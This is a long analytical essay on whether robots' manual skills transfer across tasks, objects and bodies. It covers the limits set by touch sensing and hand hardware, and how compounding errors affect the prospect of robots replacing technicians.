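In *Changes in Factor Structure of a Complex Psychomotor Test as a Function of Practice* (1954), Fleishman and Walter Hempel found that as people practiced a complicated task, their scores came to depend less on general abilities and more on something specific to that task. If robots are similar, broad training might make them passable at many tasks at once, but they would still need practice at each task to excel at it.

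Studies of grasping suggest that people rely mostly on a few types of grasp. For *Grasp Frequency and Usage in Daily Household and Machine Shop Tasks* (2013), Bullock, Zheng and colleagues filmed two housekeepers and two machinists at work. Five types of grasp accounted for 80% of the housekeepers' time, and ten accounted for 80% of the machinists'. So a robot may not need many grips. But people hold a pencil and a scalpel in much the same way, and surgery requires much harder skills than holding the scalpel.

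### The Humanoid Olympics

The best-known test of robots' manual skill is the set of 15 household challenges that Benjie Holson published in September 2025. In *Benjie's Humanoid Olympic Games*, he warned that a method that can fold laundry may not work for any other task. In a Scientific American interview, *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it*, he said he had expected some of the easy challenges to take a month or two and the hardest a year or more.

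Physical Intelligence did most of the Robot Olympics tasks in three and a half months, using versions of the same model. *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) shows its robots doing 11 of the tasks, including using a key, washing a greasy pan and making a peanut butter sandwich. The company counted only 10 because its robot had peeled an orange with a tool, which the rules forbid. It couldn't attempt to hang up a dress shirt because the robot's gripper was too wide for the sleeve. Nautilus overstated the result when it reported that the company had done all of the tasks.

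The company started from its general model, π0.6, and trained it further on each task, using less than nine hours of recordings for most tasks. On average, the robots succeeded in 52% of attempts. Understanding AI reports that the robots took four to ten times as long as a person on almost every task, and that the company used 176 successful examples to teach the robot to turn a sock inside out.

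This training may have taught the robots very little about socks and locks in general. Rivière and Denain noticed that the robot turned the key to the correct angle without looking at the keyhole, which suggests that it had learned those particular locks. Holson told Scientific American that the robots might fail with a different table, different lighting or a different sock.

But the earlier training on other tasks clearly helped. Physical Intelligence also trained an ordinary vision-language model on the Olympic tasks, without π0.6's earlier robot training. That model never succeeded, and on average it got 9% of the way through a task, compared with 72% for π0.6.

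In January 2026, Holson set 15 harder tasks for robots in *Benjie's Humanoid Olympics*, including catching an egg, hammering in a nail, putting on a duvet cover, and helping a person carry a coffee table through a door. Robots may take ten times as long as a person, so they have 46 minutes for the duvet cover.

More than seven months later, Understanding AI knew of no announced solution to any of these tasks. At a competition in August, humanoid robots broke sprinting records but struggled to hammer nails, according to Nature's *‘Robot Olympics’ reveal humanoids’ rapid progress — and flaws* (2026). By October there was progress on at least one of Holson's easier new tasks, making a bed. *A new AI model for general-purpose humanoid robots* (Fox, 2026) reports that a robot from the company Figure had made beds in homes it had never seen. Fox doesn't say whether the robot met Holson's rules,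 which require two sheets, a comforter, decorative pillows and a video without cuts.

Robots became able to do the first set of tasks at about the same time, as we would expect if the tasks shared a bottleneck, but they needed separate training for each task and succeeded only about half the time. The slower progress on the second set is only weak evidence against a single bottleneck, because companies may not have tried very hard and several of the new tasks need speed or strength that the first set didn't.

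### With and without the other training

A robot's success rate alone doesn't show transfer, because the robot may have learned everything from recordings of that one task. To measure transfer, we need to compare two models that differ only in their other training:

transfer gain = success rate with the other training − success rate without it

The gain on Holson's tasks was 52 points. In an earlier experiment, Physical Intelligence removed parts of the training data for π0.5, a model that controls mobile robots in homes. Figure made a similar comparison in 30 unfamiliar homes, where its robot tidied living rooms, made beds and folded towels. Fox attributes much of the improvement to recordings of people's everyday activities, to which more than 90,000 people contribute each week.

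| Test | What the weaker model lacked | Success with it | Success without it | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holson's tasks, π0.6 | All earlier robot training | 52% | 0% | 52 points |
| Unfamiliar homes, Figure | The new pretraining | 56% | 8% | 48 points |
| Familiar cases, π0.5 | Data from fixed robots in many other places | 83% | 57% | 26 points |
| Familiar cases, π0.5 | Older data from other kinds of robot | 83% | 67% | 16 points |
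| Familiar cases, π0.5 | Pictures and text from the web | 83% | 82% | 1 point |

The web data mattered more in unfamiliar cases, where π0.5 followed 94% of instructions with it and 80% without it. Without the data from other places, π0.5 followed only 33% of these instructions.

The Toyota Research Institute ran a larger comparison, which Rivière and Denain summarize. In 1,800 trials on real robots and 47,000 in simulation, a model with broad training did at least as well on nearly every task as models trained on a single task.

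Gains this large would be hard to explain if every task needed its own skill. But the companies tested household robots on more household tasks, so their results don't show whether learning to fold towels would make a robot any better at replacing a pump.

Training on other tasks may also do more to reduce the data a robot needs for a new task than to raise the skill it can eventually reach. According to Skild AI's *Introducing S1*, robots still need tens to hundreds of hours of recordings to do even a moderately complex task robustly. The startup cites research in which, given enough recordings of the task, a model without pretraining matched a pretrained model's best performance.

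However, needing less data per task might be enough to make the task-specific lags short. Suppose AI needs robots to learn 10,000 manual tasks. At nine hours of recordings each, that would take 90,000 hours, or a year's work for 45 people. The robots would then be about as unreliable as the ones in the Olympics. Holson told Scientific American that each step toward generalization seems to take ten times as much data. Two such steps, perhaps to unfamiliar tools and then to unfamiliar buildings, would raise the total to 9 million hours, or a year's work for 4,500 people.

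That is slightly less than the 10 million hours that JD.com plans to collect. So even if robots had to learn each task separately, recording the data wouldn't have to take decades. It would be harder to get access to 10,000 kinds of equipment and to find out which tasks were missing from the list.

### Learning from one demonstration

In August 2026 two companies announced models that can attempt a new task after a single demonstration, with no further training. If this worked for any task, most of the data problem would disappear.

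Training changes a model's parameters, the numbers inside the network that determine its output. If θ stands for the parameters, each training step changes them slightly in the direction that reduces the error:

θ → θ − η × (gradient of the error)

where η sets the size of the step. Learning from a demonstration in context leaves θ unchanged. The developer puts a recording of the task into the model's input, and the model predicts the robot's next actions from the recording together with what the robot now sees:

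next actions = *f*(demonstration, recent observations; θ)

Language models do the same thing when a user gives them a question with its answer, followed by a second question.

Generalist's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* describes a model that can take in 30 seconds of input at a time. Someone demonstrates a task once with a pair of handheld grippers, which takes 3 to 12 seconds. A 10-second demonstration leaves 20 seconds for what the robot has just seen and done.

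Suppose the demonstration shows someone unscrewing the lid of a jar. The robot's jar is in a different place, so if the robot copied the movements exactly, its gripper would miss the jar. The model has to infer that the goal is an open jar and then produce movements that suit the robot's jar. If the lid slips, the next images show this, and the model can correct the grip.

Generalist trained the model on randomly chosen stretches of people's activity in homes, warehouses and factories, without specifically training it to learn from demonstrations. The company isn't sure why that ability emerged, but one of its guesses is that it emerged because physical work is repetitive. Somebody who has just tightened one bolt often tightens another, so a model that predicts the next action well may learn to continue whatever task it has just seen.

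On ten short tasks, such as opening zippers and taking banknotes out of a wallet, Generalist's newer model succeeded 59% of the time after one demonstration. With five minutes of recordings per task and ten training steps, it succeeded 83% of the time. Its predecessor, GEN-1, had reached 99% on some simple tasks, but with about an hour of robot data for each.

#### What the robot must already have learned

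The ten training steps changed GEN-1.5's parameters by less than 0.15%, and Generalist compares such a small change to "reminding the model of something it nearly knows". A ten-second recording can't teach a robot to grasp, so the model must already have learned how to close a gripper around a thin object, how hard to pull, and how to recover when something slips. The recording shows it which of these skills to use, where, and in what order.

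This lends some support to the idea of a shared bottleneck, since the same skills evidently serve for zippers, jars and wallets. Those skills also grew with training. Over eight months, the number of extra steps GEN-1.5 needed to learn a new task fell from hundreds to tens, then to one, and finally to none. Model size mattered too, according to Li (2026) in *Gen1.5模型带来重要进展*, an article on the Chinese site ifeng. Versions of Generalist's first model, GEN-0, with a billion parameters soon stopped improving, while those with seven billion or more carried what they had learned over to new tasks more reliably.

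But a "new" task may be close to something in the training data. Li attributes this caution to Jim Fan, who leads robotics research at NVIDIA. Opening a zipper is hardly a new task for a model that has seen thousands of them.

Generalist looked for such overlaps in one case. It trained a robot on five minutes of data on sweeping a block into a bowl with a brush. When the robot was given a banana instead of the brush, it swept with the banana. When it was given a dustpan, it lifted the block with it and tipped the block into the bowl. The company searched nearly 1.9 million scenes in its training data and found nothing that closely resembled this use of a dustpan. This is good evidence that the robot improvised, although everything about the task except the tool was familiar.

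When a training set is this large, even the developer has trouble establishing what a robot has never seen. Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026) describes a robot that loaded a sweet potato into an air fryer, although nobody had recorded demonstrations of the task. The company then searched its data and found two recordings of robots closing an air fryer, plus some relevant recordings in a public data set. These looked quite different from what the robot did, so it had probably combined pieces of several tasks.

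#### Longer tasks

Skild AI trained its model S1 from the start to take instructions from a video of the task. The video may show another room or a human body instead of a robot, so the model has to learn what the demonstrator is trying to do. Skild AI shows S1 potting a plant, cooking pancakes, making coffee and assembling a kit, tasks that take up to ten minutes and were not in its training data. The robot began potting the plant 11 minutes after someone started recording the demonstration video.

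Skild also compared two versions of its model trained on the same data, one given a video of the task and the other given instructions in words. With 100,000 hours of training data, the video version succeeded at 66% of the steps in unseen tasks, and the word version at 9%. The word version needed further training on about 380 demonstrations of a task to match the video version. With 2,000 demonstrations, it reached 86%.

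The 66% overstates what the robot can do alone, because people stepped in after failures so that it could attempt every step. A robot with a 66% chance at each step and no second tries would complete a ten-step task only 1.6% of the time (0.66¹⁰). S1 often tries again when it fails, so it should finish tasks more often than this, but we can't calculate how much more often from the step rate.

The two versions learned from the same recordings, so they had presumably acquired similar physical skills, yet the one that could see what to do did seven times better. Part of what looks like poor transfer of manual skill may therefore be a failure to understand the task. The air fryer result also suggests this. When π0.7 was given only the instruction to load the sweet potato, it made a few false starts and didn't finish, but it did much better when a person talked it through the steps.

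An AGI could do that coaching, which would support the intelligence version of the argument. It might also produce the demonstrations, which a person would otherwise have to give at least once for each new task. Generalist reports that GEN-1.5 can learn some tasks from a demonstration recorded entirely in simulation, though its main training included no simulated data.

Robots outside these two companies have also learned tasks from one demonstration. TechRadar's *A robot just learned 1,000 tasks in a single day* describes a study in *Science Robotics* in which a real robot arm learned 1,000 tasks, including placing, folding and inserting objects, from one demonstration each. The system divided each action into simpler phases and reused what it had learned from earlier tasks.

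### Objects, places, robots and durations

A robot can apply a skill to a new object and still fail in a new building, so it helps to consider transfer to new objects separately from transfer to new buildings.

Results on new objects are mixed. In May 2026 Understanding AI reported from a pharmaceutical warehouse where a robot from the Chinese company Galbot took boxes off shelves and put them into a chute. The robot took around 40 seconds per item, though Galbot said its newer installations were twice as fast. Galbot had to train the robot to pick up each new item the warehouse added.

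The company said this took only five minutes, which is a minor delay for warehouse staff who know what they are about to stock. A repair robot would have more difficulty, because it might encounter an unfamiliar clamp only after taking the machine apart.

Other robots are better at transferring skills to new objects and settings. Rivière and Denain found that some warehouse robots reliably pick thousands of types of object, and that π0.6 folded 50 unfamiliar items of laundry in an unfamiliar home. Skild AI tested S1 by moving objects up to 30 centimeters from their positions in the demonstration, then replacing them with different objects that served the same purpose. S1 handled both changes, but its performance dropped significantly when the new positions forced it to do half of the actions with the other arm, because it then needed a different plan.

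Manual skill is probably hardest to transfer between objects that need different movements. Generalist's chief executive, Pete Florence, gave Understanding AI the example of a robot that has learned to put a lunchbox into a backpack with a zipper and then gets one with buckles. It's unclear whether current robots could adapt. A chip factory has many kinds of pipe fitting that do the same job but open in different ways.

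Transfer to new places has come further, at least for homes. Florence considers the problem of changing backgrounds basically solved for his company's robots. π0.5 was trained on data from about 104 homes, and Rivière and Denain report that it performed nearly as well in new homes as a model trained in the test homes. Figure's 56% success rate in 30 unfamiliar homes is a stricter measure because it counts only fully completed tasks.

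Results on public benchmarks look worse. π0.5 scored only 20.5% on one of them, MolmoSpaces, and a smaller version adapted by another company scored 30.8%, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Robotics & physical AI*. These scores aren't directly comparable with the companies' own results, but they are a reason not to assume that a model will do as well on someone else's test.

In the strongest result on new robots, Physical Intelligence's π0.7 folded shirts with a pair of heavy industrial arms, although all its recordings of folding came from other robots, mainly a much smaller one. The model had to move quite differently, yet it succeeded as often as human operators did when they first tried the task on the heavy arms. Those operators had spent an average of 375 hours controlling robots.

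Dream Labs' *Zero-Shot to New Robots* (2026) goes further, with a model that controls robots from which it has no recordings. Its predecessor, in February, needed 30 minutes of data from a new robot. The company shows the new model, Dream-1, controlling 27 unfamiliar robots in simulation and some real ones, including an 18-year-old research robot called the PR2. But the company chose which simulated attempts to show, so readers can't tell from them how often the model succeeds.

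These robots, like the ones on which π0.7 folded shirts, have two arms with simple pincers. Skill evidently transfers between robots with similar bodies, which would help a company that uses arms from several manufacturers. These tests don't show whether skill would transfer to a robot that hangs from a pylon by one arm and works with the other.

Long tasks are the least explored. GEN-1.5 can chain two demonstrated tasks, such as unzipping a pouch and taking money out of it, but everything has to fit in its 30 seconds of input. S1 can take ten minutes of input. Understanding AI reports that a recent model from Physical Intelligence can remember up to 15 minutes by summarizing what it has seen in text. Many repairs take hours, and a technician may need to remember in the afternoon which bolts came off in the morning. AGI could presumably keep such records for the robot, though it would have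 to notice which details mattered.

### A test of whether tasks fall together

Most of these experiments took place in homes or on tables. The roboticist Chris Paxton pointed out, and Understanding AI repeats, that even among humanoid robots already at work, a large share pick up fairly rigid objects, turn packages, pack boxes or fold clothes.

The closest task to data-center work in Rivière and Denain's review is connecting three kinds of cable inside a PC case. No robot had attempted the whole task when they wrote in February 2026. The battery maker CATL says its humanoid robots plug connectors on flexible cables into battery packs as fast as people do, with 99% reliability. That shows robots can handle cables, but CATL can arrange the packs so that every connector is easy to reach.

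Developers also still train their models for each use. In October 2026 Physical Intelligence began offering outside companies access to its latest models. The company's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) explains that customers upload recordings of their own application and use them to train the model further. The company would have less reason to design the service this way if the models already did most jobs well without extra training.

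An average success rate doesn't show whether the remaining tasks share a bottleneck. A robot that averages 60% on ten tasks might succeed 60% of the time at each, which suggests that the same improvement would help with all ten. Or it might always succeed at six and never at the other four, which suggests that those four require something else. Generalist reports an average of 59% for GEN-1.5, with a standard deviation of 10 points. If the standard deviation describes differences between tasks, the success rates for most of the ten were fairly close together, but it may instead describe the uncertainty of the average.

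A better test would give the same tasks to several generations of models. People who don't work for the developers could choose 100 maintenance jobs from power stations, chip factories and data centers, and keep the list secret. For each job, the robot would get the manual and one demonstration, then have to do the whole job at an unfamiliar site without help. The testers would count how many jobs each model could complete at least 95% of the time. The table gives two invented results.

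| | First model | Second model | Third model | Fourth model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most jobs share a bottleneck | 3 | 6 | 88 | 97 |
| Jobs need different skills | 3 | 27 | 52 | 74 |

In the first row, the third model can do 82 more jobs than the second. In the second row, each model adds roughly 20 to 25 jobs. The last model in the first row still cannot do three jobs, any of which could be a weakest link.

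The test should also compare two copies of a model, one trained on all the data and the other on the same data without one family of tasks, such as work with threaded parts (bolts, pipe fittings and jar lids). If the second copy learned to tighten a bolt from one demonstration nearly as well as the first, its skill must have come from other kinds of handling. If it failed, the apparent generality of current models would owe more to the breadth of their training data, and each missing family of tasks could cause a separate delay.

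Holson's lists come closest to meeting the first part of this test, because an outsider chose the tasks. But he published the tasks in advance, which lets companies train for each one, and none of them involves repairing a machine.

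## Whether the limit lies in the robot's control or in its hands

When a robot fails to replace a seal, either its software doesn't use its hands well enough or the hands can't do the job. If the software is the limit, a company could send a better version to a million existing robots overnight. Replacing the hands would take longer, because somebody has to design, manufacture and fit new ones, and a hand that suits wiring may not suit rusted bolts.

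Roboticists disagree about whether the limit lies in the robot's control or in its hands. In Quanta Magazine's *Why Do Humanoid Robots Still Struggle With the Small Stuff?* (2026), Russ Tedrake calls the hardware exceptional and says people who blame it are making excuses. Rodney Brooks thinks no human-like robot hand has shown much general dexterity, and that the way companies now train humanoids won't change this.

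### Brooks's argument about touch

Brooks published his argument in September 2025. It goes roughly as follows:

1. Neural networks learned to transcribe speech, label images and write text from large amounts of data. In each case, engineers first converted the raw signal into a form that kept what mattered.
2. For speech and images, the engineers could build on long experience of recording and transmitting signals for people to hear or see elsewhere. For text, they could build on writing.
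3. Human dexterity depends on touch.
4. Nobody has comparable methods for recording touch, transmitting it or playing it back.
5. Companies train humanoids mostly on video and teleoperation, which capture almost none of what a hand feels.
6. So collecting more of the same data won't make the robots dexterous.

Speech processing illustrates the first two steps. Software typically cuts a recording into overlapping frames of about 25 milliseconds and splits each frame into frequency bands. Telephone engineers had already worked out which parts of the signal a listener needs, because they wanted to fit more calls onto a wire. Nobody has worked out which parts of the signal a robot needs when its fingertip slides over a screw thread.

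For the third step, Brooks cites research on the hand's sensors. The hairless skin of one hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, including about 1,000 in each fingertip. Some respond to steady pressure and others to changes, including the tiny vibrations when an object starts to slip. Muscles and tendons also sense stretch and tension. In a video from Roland Johansson's laboratory in Sweden, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. With her fingertips anesthetized, she fumbles repeatedly and takes four times as long.

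Brooks also suspects that robots are learning the wrong thing. Most learn to choose the next action directly from current sensor readings, while people seem to follow a plan and use touch to adjust it. He expected it to take more than ten years for anyone to profit from humanoids with even minimal dexterity. His company builds wheeled warehouse robots that compete with humanoids for investment, so he isn't a neutral observer.

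The claim about missing data is well supported. Scott Kuindersma, formerly of Boston Dynamics, told Quanta Magazine that video and human demonstrations lack many of the signals a robot needs to control force intelligently. But the data may not stay missing. Brooks himself describes a device from Pulkit Agrawal's group at MIT that fixes a robot hand about 10 centimeters from a person's gloved hand. The person moves the robot's fingers and feels the forces on its joints, while the robot's touch sensors record the contact.

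The step from 3 to 6 is weaker. People may rely on touch for tasks that a robot could do in some other way.

### Force, stiffness and speed

Agrawal told Quanta Magazine that robots must master force and inertia before they can work like people. Carolina Parada of Google DeepMind acknowledged that vision-language-action models basically learn to move between poses. This approach fails when a small error in position produces a large force.

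Engineers have had a method for this for more than 40 years. They program an arm to behave as if a spring connected it to its target:

force = *k* × (target position − actual position)

where *k* is the stiffness of the imaginary spring. Suppose a robot is writing on a whiteboard and its target is 5 millimeters behind the surface by mistake. With a stiffness of 10,000 newtons per meter, it presses with 50 newtons, about the weight of a 5-kilogram bag, and crushes the marker. With a stiffness of 200, it presses with 1 newton. Kuindersma would make the spring soft toward the board and stiff along it, so that the letters stay neat. But the engineer has to know the task well enough to choose those directions, and somebody would have to choose again for a pipe fitting.

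Many robots avoid the problem by moving slowly. A moving arm's energy is ½*mv*², so at a tenth of the speed it hits things with only a hundredth of the energy. Agrawal compares this to pushing a chair with a car, which is possible if the driver creeps forward. Slowness raises the cost of robot labor, but it needn't keep AI dependent on people, since ten slow robots can often replace one quick worker. Some jobs, however, such as hammering, can't be done at a tenth of the speed.

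Agrawal's remedy is mainly better control. His group trains simulated humanoids to yield when something pushes back. Daniela Rus, who directs MIT's computer science and AI laboratory, puts more weight on hardware. In the World Economic Forum's *The hardest advances in robotics are behind us*, she says that robots need better sensors because they lack anything like skin. She adds that a robot that washes dishes or folds clothes might cost half a million dollars.

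Some of the hardware for sensing force already exists. Newer electric motors convert current into force so predictably that the motor can also serve as a force sensor. The robot can therefore measure how hard a joint is pushing, but not where an object touches the finger or whether it is slipping.

### What people can do with poor hands

Teleoperation helps distinguish limits in a robot's control from limits in its hardware. If a person can make a robot do a task that its software can't, the body is good enough for that task and the limit is in the software. Binder gives the example of NEO, a $20,000 humanoid that a remote operator used to load a dishwasher, fetch a bottle from a refrigerator and fold laundry. In chip factories, technicians use Lam Research's robot arm to tighten vacuum-chamber bolts.

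A failure under teleoperation proves much less, because the operator usually can't feel what the robot touches. And a success applies only to the task tested. Binder found that the humanoid demonstrations were mostly light household work, done slowly and clumsily, with no digging or power tools. Choreographed videos also don't show how often the robot fails. Industrial arms can lift up to 2,300 kilograms, so Binder thinks companies have chosen to make home robots weak for safety. But an arm that strong wouldn't fit between the pipes in a pump room.

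The operator also has a lifetime of experience with touch, and can tell roughly how heavy a wet towel will feel by seeing it sag. Teleoperation therefore shows that a robot can do some tasks without a sense of touch, but not that it could learn them that way.

#### Hooks

Binder notes that some amputees farm, weld and work in construction with a split hook, a pair of rigid fingers that the wearer moves with a cable. *Case-study of a user-driven prosthetic arm design* (Schweitzer, Thali and Egger, 2018) describes the experience of Schweitzer, a forensic doctor who has lost one arm below the elbow. He examines bodies at death scenes and has to pull or lift 60 to 90 kilograms. He compared an $80,000 motorized hand with a cable-operated arm that takes simple hooks and grippers.

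The motorized hand was too weak to turn a body, dropped things, and lost its control signal after its user had sweated for ten minutes. Its thin gloves could tear within ten minutes of light work. Schweitzer and colleagues estimated that the hardware cost $198 per working hour, compared with about $5 for the cable-operated arm.

So a skilled user can do demanding work with a very simple gripper, and a more human-looking hand can be worse. This supports Tedrake's view that intelligence matters most. It also shows that complicated hands are hard to make durable. *User-relevant factors determining prosthesis choice*, which combines earlier studies with focus groups, likewise finds that users consider cable-operated prostheses more durable than motorized ones.

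But Schweitzer can feel through the cable how hard he is gripping, and his other hand is intact. He rated some tasks, including typing and carrying equipment, as going at least as well without a prosthesis. He also helped develop the arm that won the comparison.

Other amputees often change jobs. *Usability Assessment of Body Controlled Electric Hand Prostheses* cites a 1985 study in which 75% of people who returned to work after an amputation changed their type of occupation, typically from industrial jobs to service, office or sales work, and 21% went back to their old job. The study included people who had lost legs, so it doesn't measure what hooks can do, but it is a reason not to generalize from the welders.

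#### Numb fingers

Anesthetic experiments remove touch while leaving the rest of the hand unchanged. In *Acute Loss of Tactile Input Leads to General Compensatory Changes* (2025), Ung, Magnotti and colleagues numbed the thumb and two fingers of 11 people, who then moved metal pegs 6 millimeters wide between a tray and a pegboard with 6.5-millimeter holes. Everyone completed the task, but they took markedly longer and used different forces.

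Numbing people's fingers also changed how they used their eyes. In the first group of five, people's gaze normally ran about 159 milliseconds ahead of their hand while they placed pegs. With numb fingers, the lead fell to 73 milliseconds because they kept watching the hand instead of looking ahead. They watched it more closely even when it was empty.

Lifting an object seems to need less touch than fitting a peg. In *Temporary Nerve Block at Selected Digits Revealed Hand Motor Deficits*, people with numb fingers lifted a 665-gram object without dropping it and gripped it about as hard as usual. In earlier experiments with lighter objects, people with numb fingers squeezed too hard.

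All of this is evidence that dexterity is possible without fingertip sensation. But the participants in the peg experiment could compensate by looking at the pegs, which wouldn't have worked for a nut behind a pipe.

#### Cameras instead of touch

Robots can also substitute sight for touch. Brooks had used Holson's first 15 challenges to illustrate how much human-like manipulation involves. Physical Intelligence's robots completed most of them, and Holson, who works with Brooks, told Scientific American that these robots have no force sensors. Instead, a camera on the wrist shows the rubber on the fingers and the object deforming. When the robot spreads peanut butter, the camera shows the knife bending and the bread flattening.

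This applies the spring formula in reverse. If a rubber fingertip compresses by 1 millimeter per newton, a grip of 3 newtons compresses it by 3 millimeters, which a nearby camera can detect. A steel wrench might need 1,000 newtons to bend by a millimeter. If the robot pulls on it with 100 newtons, the wrench bends by only a tenth of a millimeter, which a camera would probably miss. The motors might still register the force.

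The robots' success is the clearest evidence against Brooks, but Holson still thinks it is an open question whether cameras are enough for everything. Vision has the advantage for now partly because touch sensors are worse, more expensive and more fragile than cameras.

### Robot hands in late 2026

Robot hands have improved quickly in some respects. Gasgoo's *Dextrous Hands* (2026) reports that more than 20 companies exhibited them at an AI conference in Shanghai in July. Several had about as many degrees of freedom as a human hand, and one company announced a hand with 42 that can be controlled independently. Robot hands have also become stronger. The Linker Hand O30 weighs 740 grams and has a rated load of 30 kilograms, and the 290-gram Pantheon Hand 20 grips with a force of 500 newtons.

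Touch sensing is much further behind. The table compares three of the hands in Gasgoo's article with a human hand, using Brooks's figure for the receptors.

| Hand | Degrees of freedom | Touch sensing |
|---|---|---|
| Human | about 20–22 | about 17,000 receptors |
| OmniHand 3 Ultra-M | 20 | over 300 points on the palm, plus five fingertip sensors |
| Unitree Dex5-1 | not given | 94 sensors |
| XHAND 1 PRO | 21 | 18 sensors |

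According to *Data-driven design guide for vibrotactile display layouts by continuous mapping*, a human fingertip has up to 241 touch-sensitive nerve fibers per square centimeter. At that density, 0.4 square centimeters of fingertip has as many of these fibers as the entire Dex5-1 hand has sensors.

The sensor counts exaggerate the gap somewhat. The OmniHand's fingertip sensors are visual, which usually means that a tiny camera records a soft pad deforming from the inside, so one sensor can distinguish many points. The XHAND's sensors can detect a force of a hundredth of a newton. Nobody knows how many sensors a repair robot needs, but the anesthetic experiments suggest that it may need very few for work in plain view.

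Price is becoming less of an obstacle. *China's price war cuts humanoid robot hand costs in half* (Liao, 2026) reports that competition in China has halved the cost of humanoid hands, though not of high-precision parts. Reliability is a bigger problem. Brooks wrote in 2025 that nobody had made jointed fingers strong and durable enough for real industrial use. A year later, *Robot hands get cheaper, but factories still want proof* (Wang, 2026) reported that suppliers still had to prove that many-fingered hands could do factory work reliably at a competitive cost.

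Tesla's experience suggests that both hands and control are holding humanoids back. The Information's *Tesla’s Optimus Hits Snags in Hands, Suppliers as Scale-Up Begins* reports that the company raised production of its humanoid about tenfold within months but had trouble manufacturing the intricate hands. *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem* (Lambert, 2026) reports that in October Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, gave late 2027 as the target for customer deliveries and named hands, durability and AI as the difficulties.

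Better touch may not require a new hand. ARIA (2026), a British research funding agency, describes an electronic skin called TACTO that its maker, Touchlab, designed to fit more than 80% of grippers. Engineers have added it to at least seven kinds of robot hand, and one of those hands can hold ice without dropping it. Touchlab's founder, Zaki Hussein, points out that a touch sensor is part of the physical contact. Unlike a camera, which can work from a distance, a sensor on a fingertip has to withstand scrapes and affects how the finger grips.

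If skins like this become durable, companies could add them to robots already in use. That would be slower than a software update but much faster than replacing the robots.

### Binder's hardest cases

Binder is least sure about work done by feel, work with floppy materials, and work that needs strong force in awkward positions. These make up a minority of repair and installation work, but any of them could include a weakest link.

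#### Work out of sight

Technicians often have to plug in connectors behind flanges or reach fasteners inside cabinets. Scientific American gives the household example of finding one shirt in a packed gym bag by its texture and shape. Binder expects automation to lag longest in this kind of work, because today's grippers have almost no sense of touch.

When a robot can't see what its hands are doing, it could sometimes use a small camera on a flexible stalk or remove the panel that blocks its view. Where neither is possible, it needs touch. Researchers have shown that touch can be enough in principle. TechSpot describes a four-fingered hand from Columbia University that recognizes shape and texture by touch alone and can cradle a paper cylinder, though it still drops things. The developer of another hand says a future version will need far more sensors on its palm and the sides of its fingers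 for work such as writing with a pencil.

#### Cables and other floppy materials

A wire harness is the bundle of cables that connects the electrical parts of a car or machine. Machines can already cut, strip, crimp, splice and tape the wires, but according to Binder none can route a whole harness. Laboratory robots are only starting to lay single wires into clamps.

Handling a cable is hard partly because the robot has to predict how the cable will move. If the robot pulls one end, a loop elsewhere may catch on a bracket. Models trained on video are getting better at predicting this, and AGI should be better still. The robot also has to close its fingers at the moment the cable touches them, and even a crude sensor would help with that.

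Cost is another reason people still do nearly all harness work. Designs vary a great deal, and low-wage labor has been cheaper than building a machine for each one. So the lack of automation doesn't prove that robots need better hands for this work.

#### Force in awkward positions

A standing robot can push only so hard before it tips over. Suppose it weighs 60 kilograms, its center of mass is 15 centimeters in front of its heels, and it pushes forward at a height of 1.2 meters without leaning. It starts to tip backward at

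60 × 9.8 × 0.15 / 1.2 ≈ 74 newtons

Without leaning or bracing itself, the robot can apply a torque of about 22 newton-meters with a wrench 30 centimeters long, while mechanics tighten the wheel nuts on many cars to around 100 newton-meters. Better touch or finger control would hardly change this limit. The robot needs to lean or brace itself, which lets a person push about three times as hard. Binder suggests that a robot could clip itself to a structure or clamp onto a heavy cart.

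The hand also has to be strong without being too large to reach the bolt. *Robot Hands Are Getting Better*, a post on the Substack newsletter It Can Think, describes strength, compactness and precision as competing demands. It lists tool use among the jobs that need hands with more joints, which are harder to make strong and durable. The Pantheon hand's motors are outside the hand, which may explain how it grips so hard for its weight, but the robot still needs room for them.

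#### One bottleneck or several

Limited touch sensing holds robots back with connectors, hidden fasteners and other work they can't see. Better touch would also help them handle cables and notice when a thread is about to strip. A post on robot hands in Communications of the ACM predicts that millimeter precision with force control finer than a newton would immediately make possible uses such as minimally invasive surgery. This is the same kind of claim as the dexterity version of the argument, but about a narrower capability.

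A sense of touch would not solve the problem of bracing, which requires clamps, stronger joints and bodies that fit the space. It also would not help much in predicting where a cable will go. The three cases therefore have at least three causes, but AGI would probably solve the prediction problem, and engineers could start on the clamps now.

Dexterity could thus arrive in two stages. Better control would first let existing robots do much of the work they can see, and this improvement could spread quickly. Work by feel would come later, once there were durable sensors and enough recordings of touch to train on. Robots with the new skins could collect those recordings while they worked, so the second stage might also spread quickly once it began. Until then, AI would still need people for work by feel, such as plugging in connectors hidden from view.

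## From a capable robot to machines that replace the last workers

When a robot first replaces a pump, it shows that a machine can do the job. But the factory could do without its technicians only if the robot succeeded nearly every time and kept working for years, and if other machines could repair it.

### Errors that add up

A robot that gets each step right 99% of the time but can't recover from a mistake would complete a 100-step pump replacement only 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰). To complete 99% of jobs, it would have to get each step right 99.99% of the time, making a hundredth as many mistakes. Current models aren't reliable enough to string together tens or hundreds of different subtasks, according to Understanding AI.

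A robot that can notice and correct its mistakes needs much less improvement. If it corrects a fraction *c* of them, its chance of completing each step is 0.99 + 0.01*c*.

| Share of mistakes corrected | Success per step | Success over 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 37% |
| Half | 99.5% | 61% |
| 90% | 99.9% | 90% |
| 99% | 99.99% | 99% |

Correcting nine mistakes in ten raises the success rate from 37% to 90%, even if the robot's hands are no steadier. Technicians also catch and correct their mistakes, picking up bolts they drop and testing a seal before they restart the pump. AGI should be good at planning such checks.

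Some mistakes can't be corrected because they break something, and others recur because their cause remains. If a robot misjudges how a certain clamp opens, it will probably misjudge it again on the second try, and so will every other robot that runs the same model. If one mistake in 100 is of either kind, about one job in 100 would still need outside help, since the robot makes an average of one mistake per job. A site with 2,000 repairs a year would call a person about 20 times, which is very little work, but somebody has to be available to do it.

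### Robots that wear out

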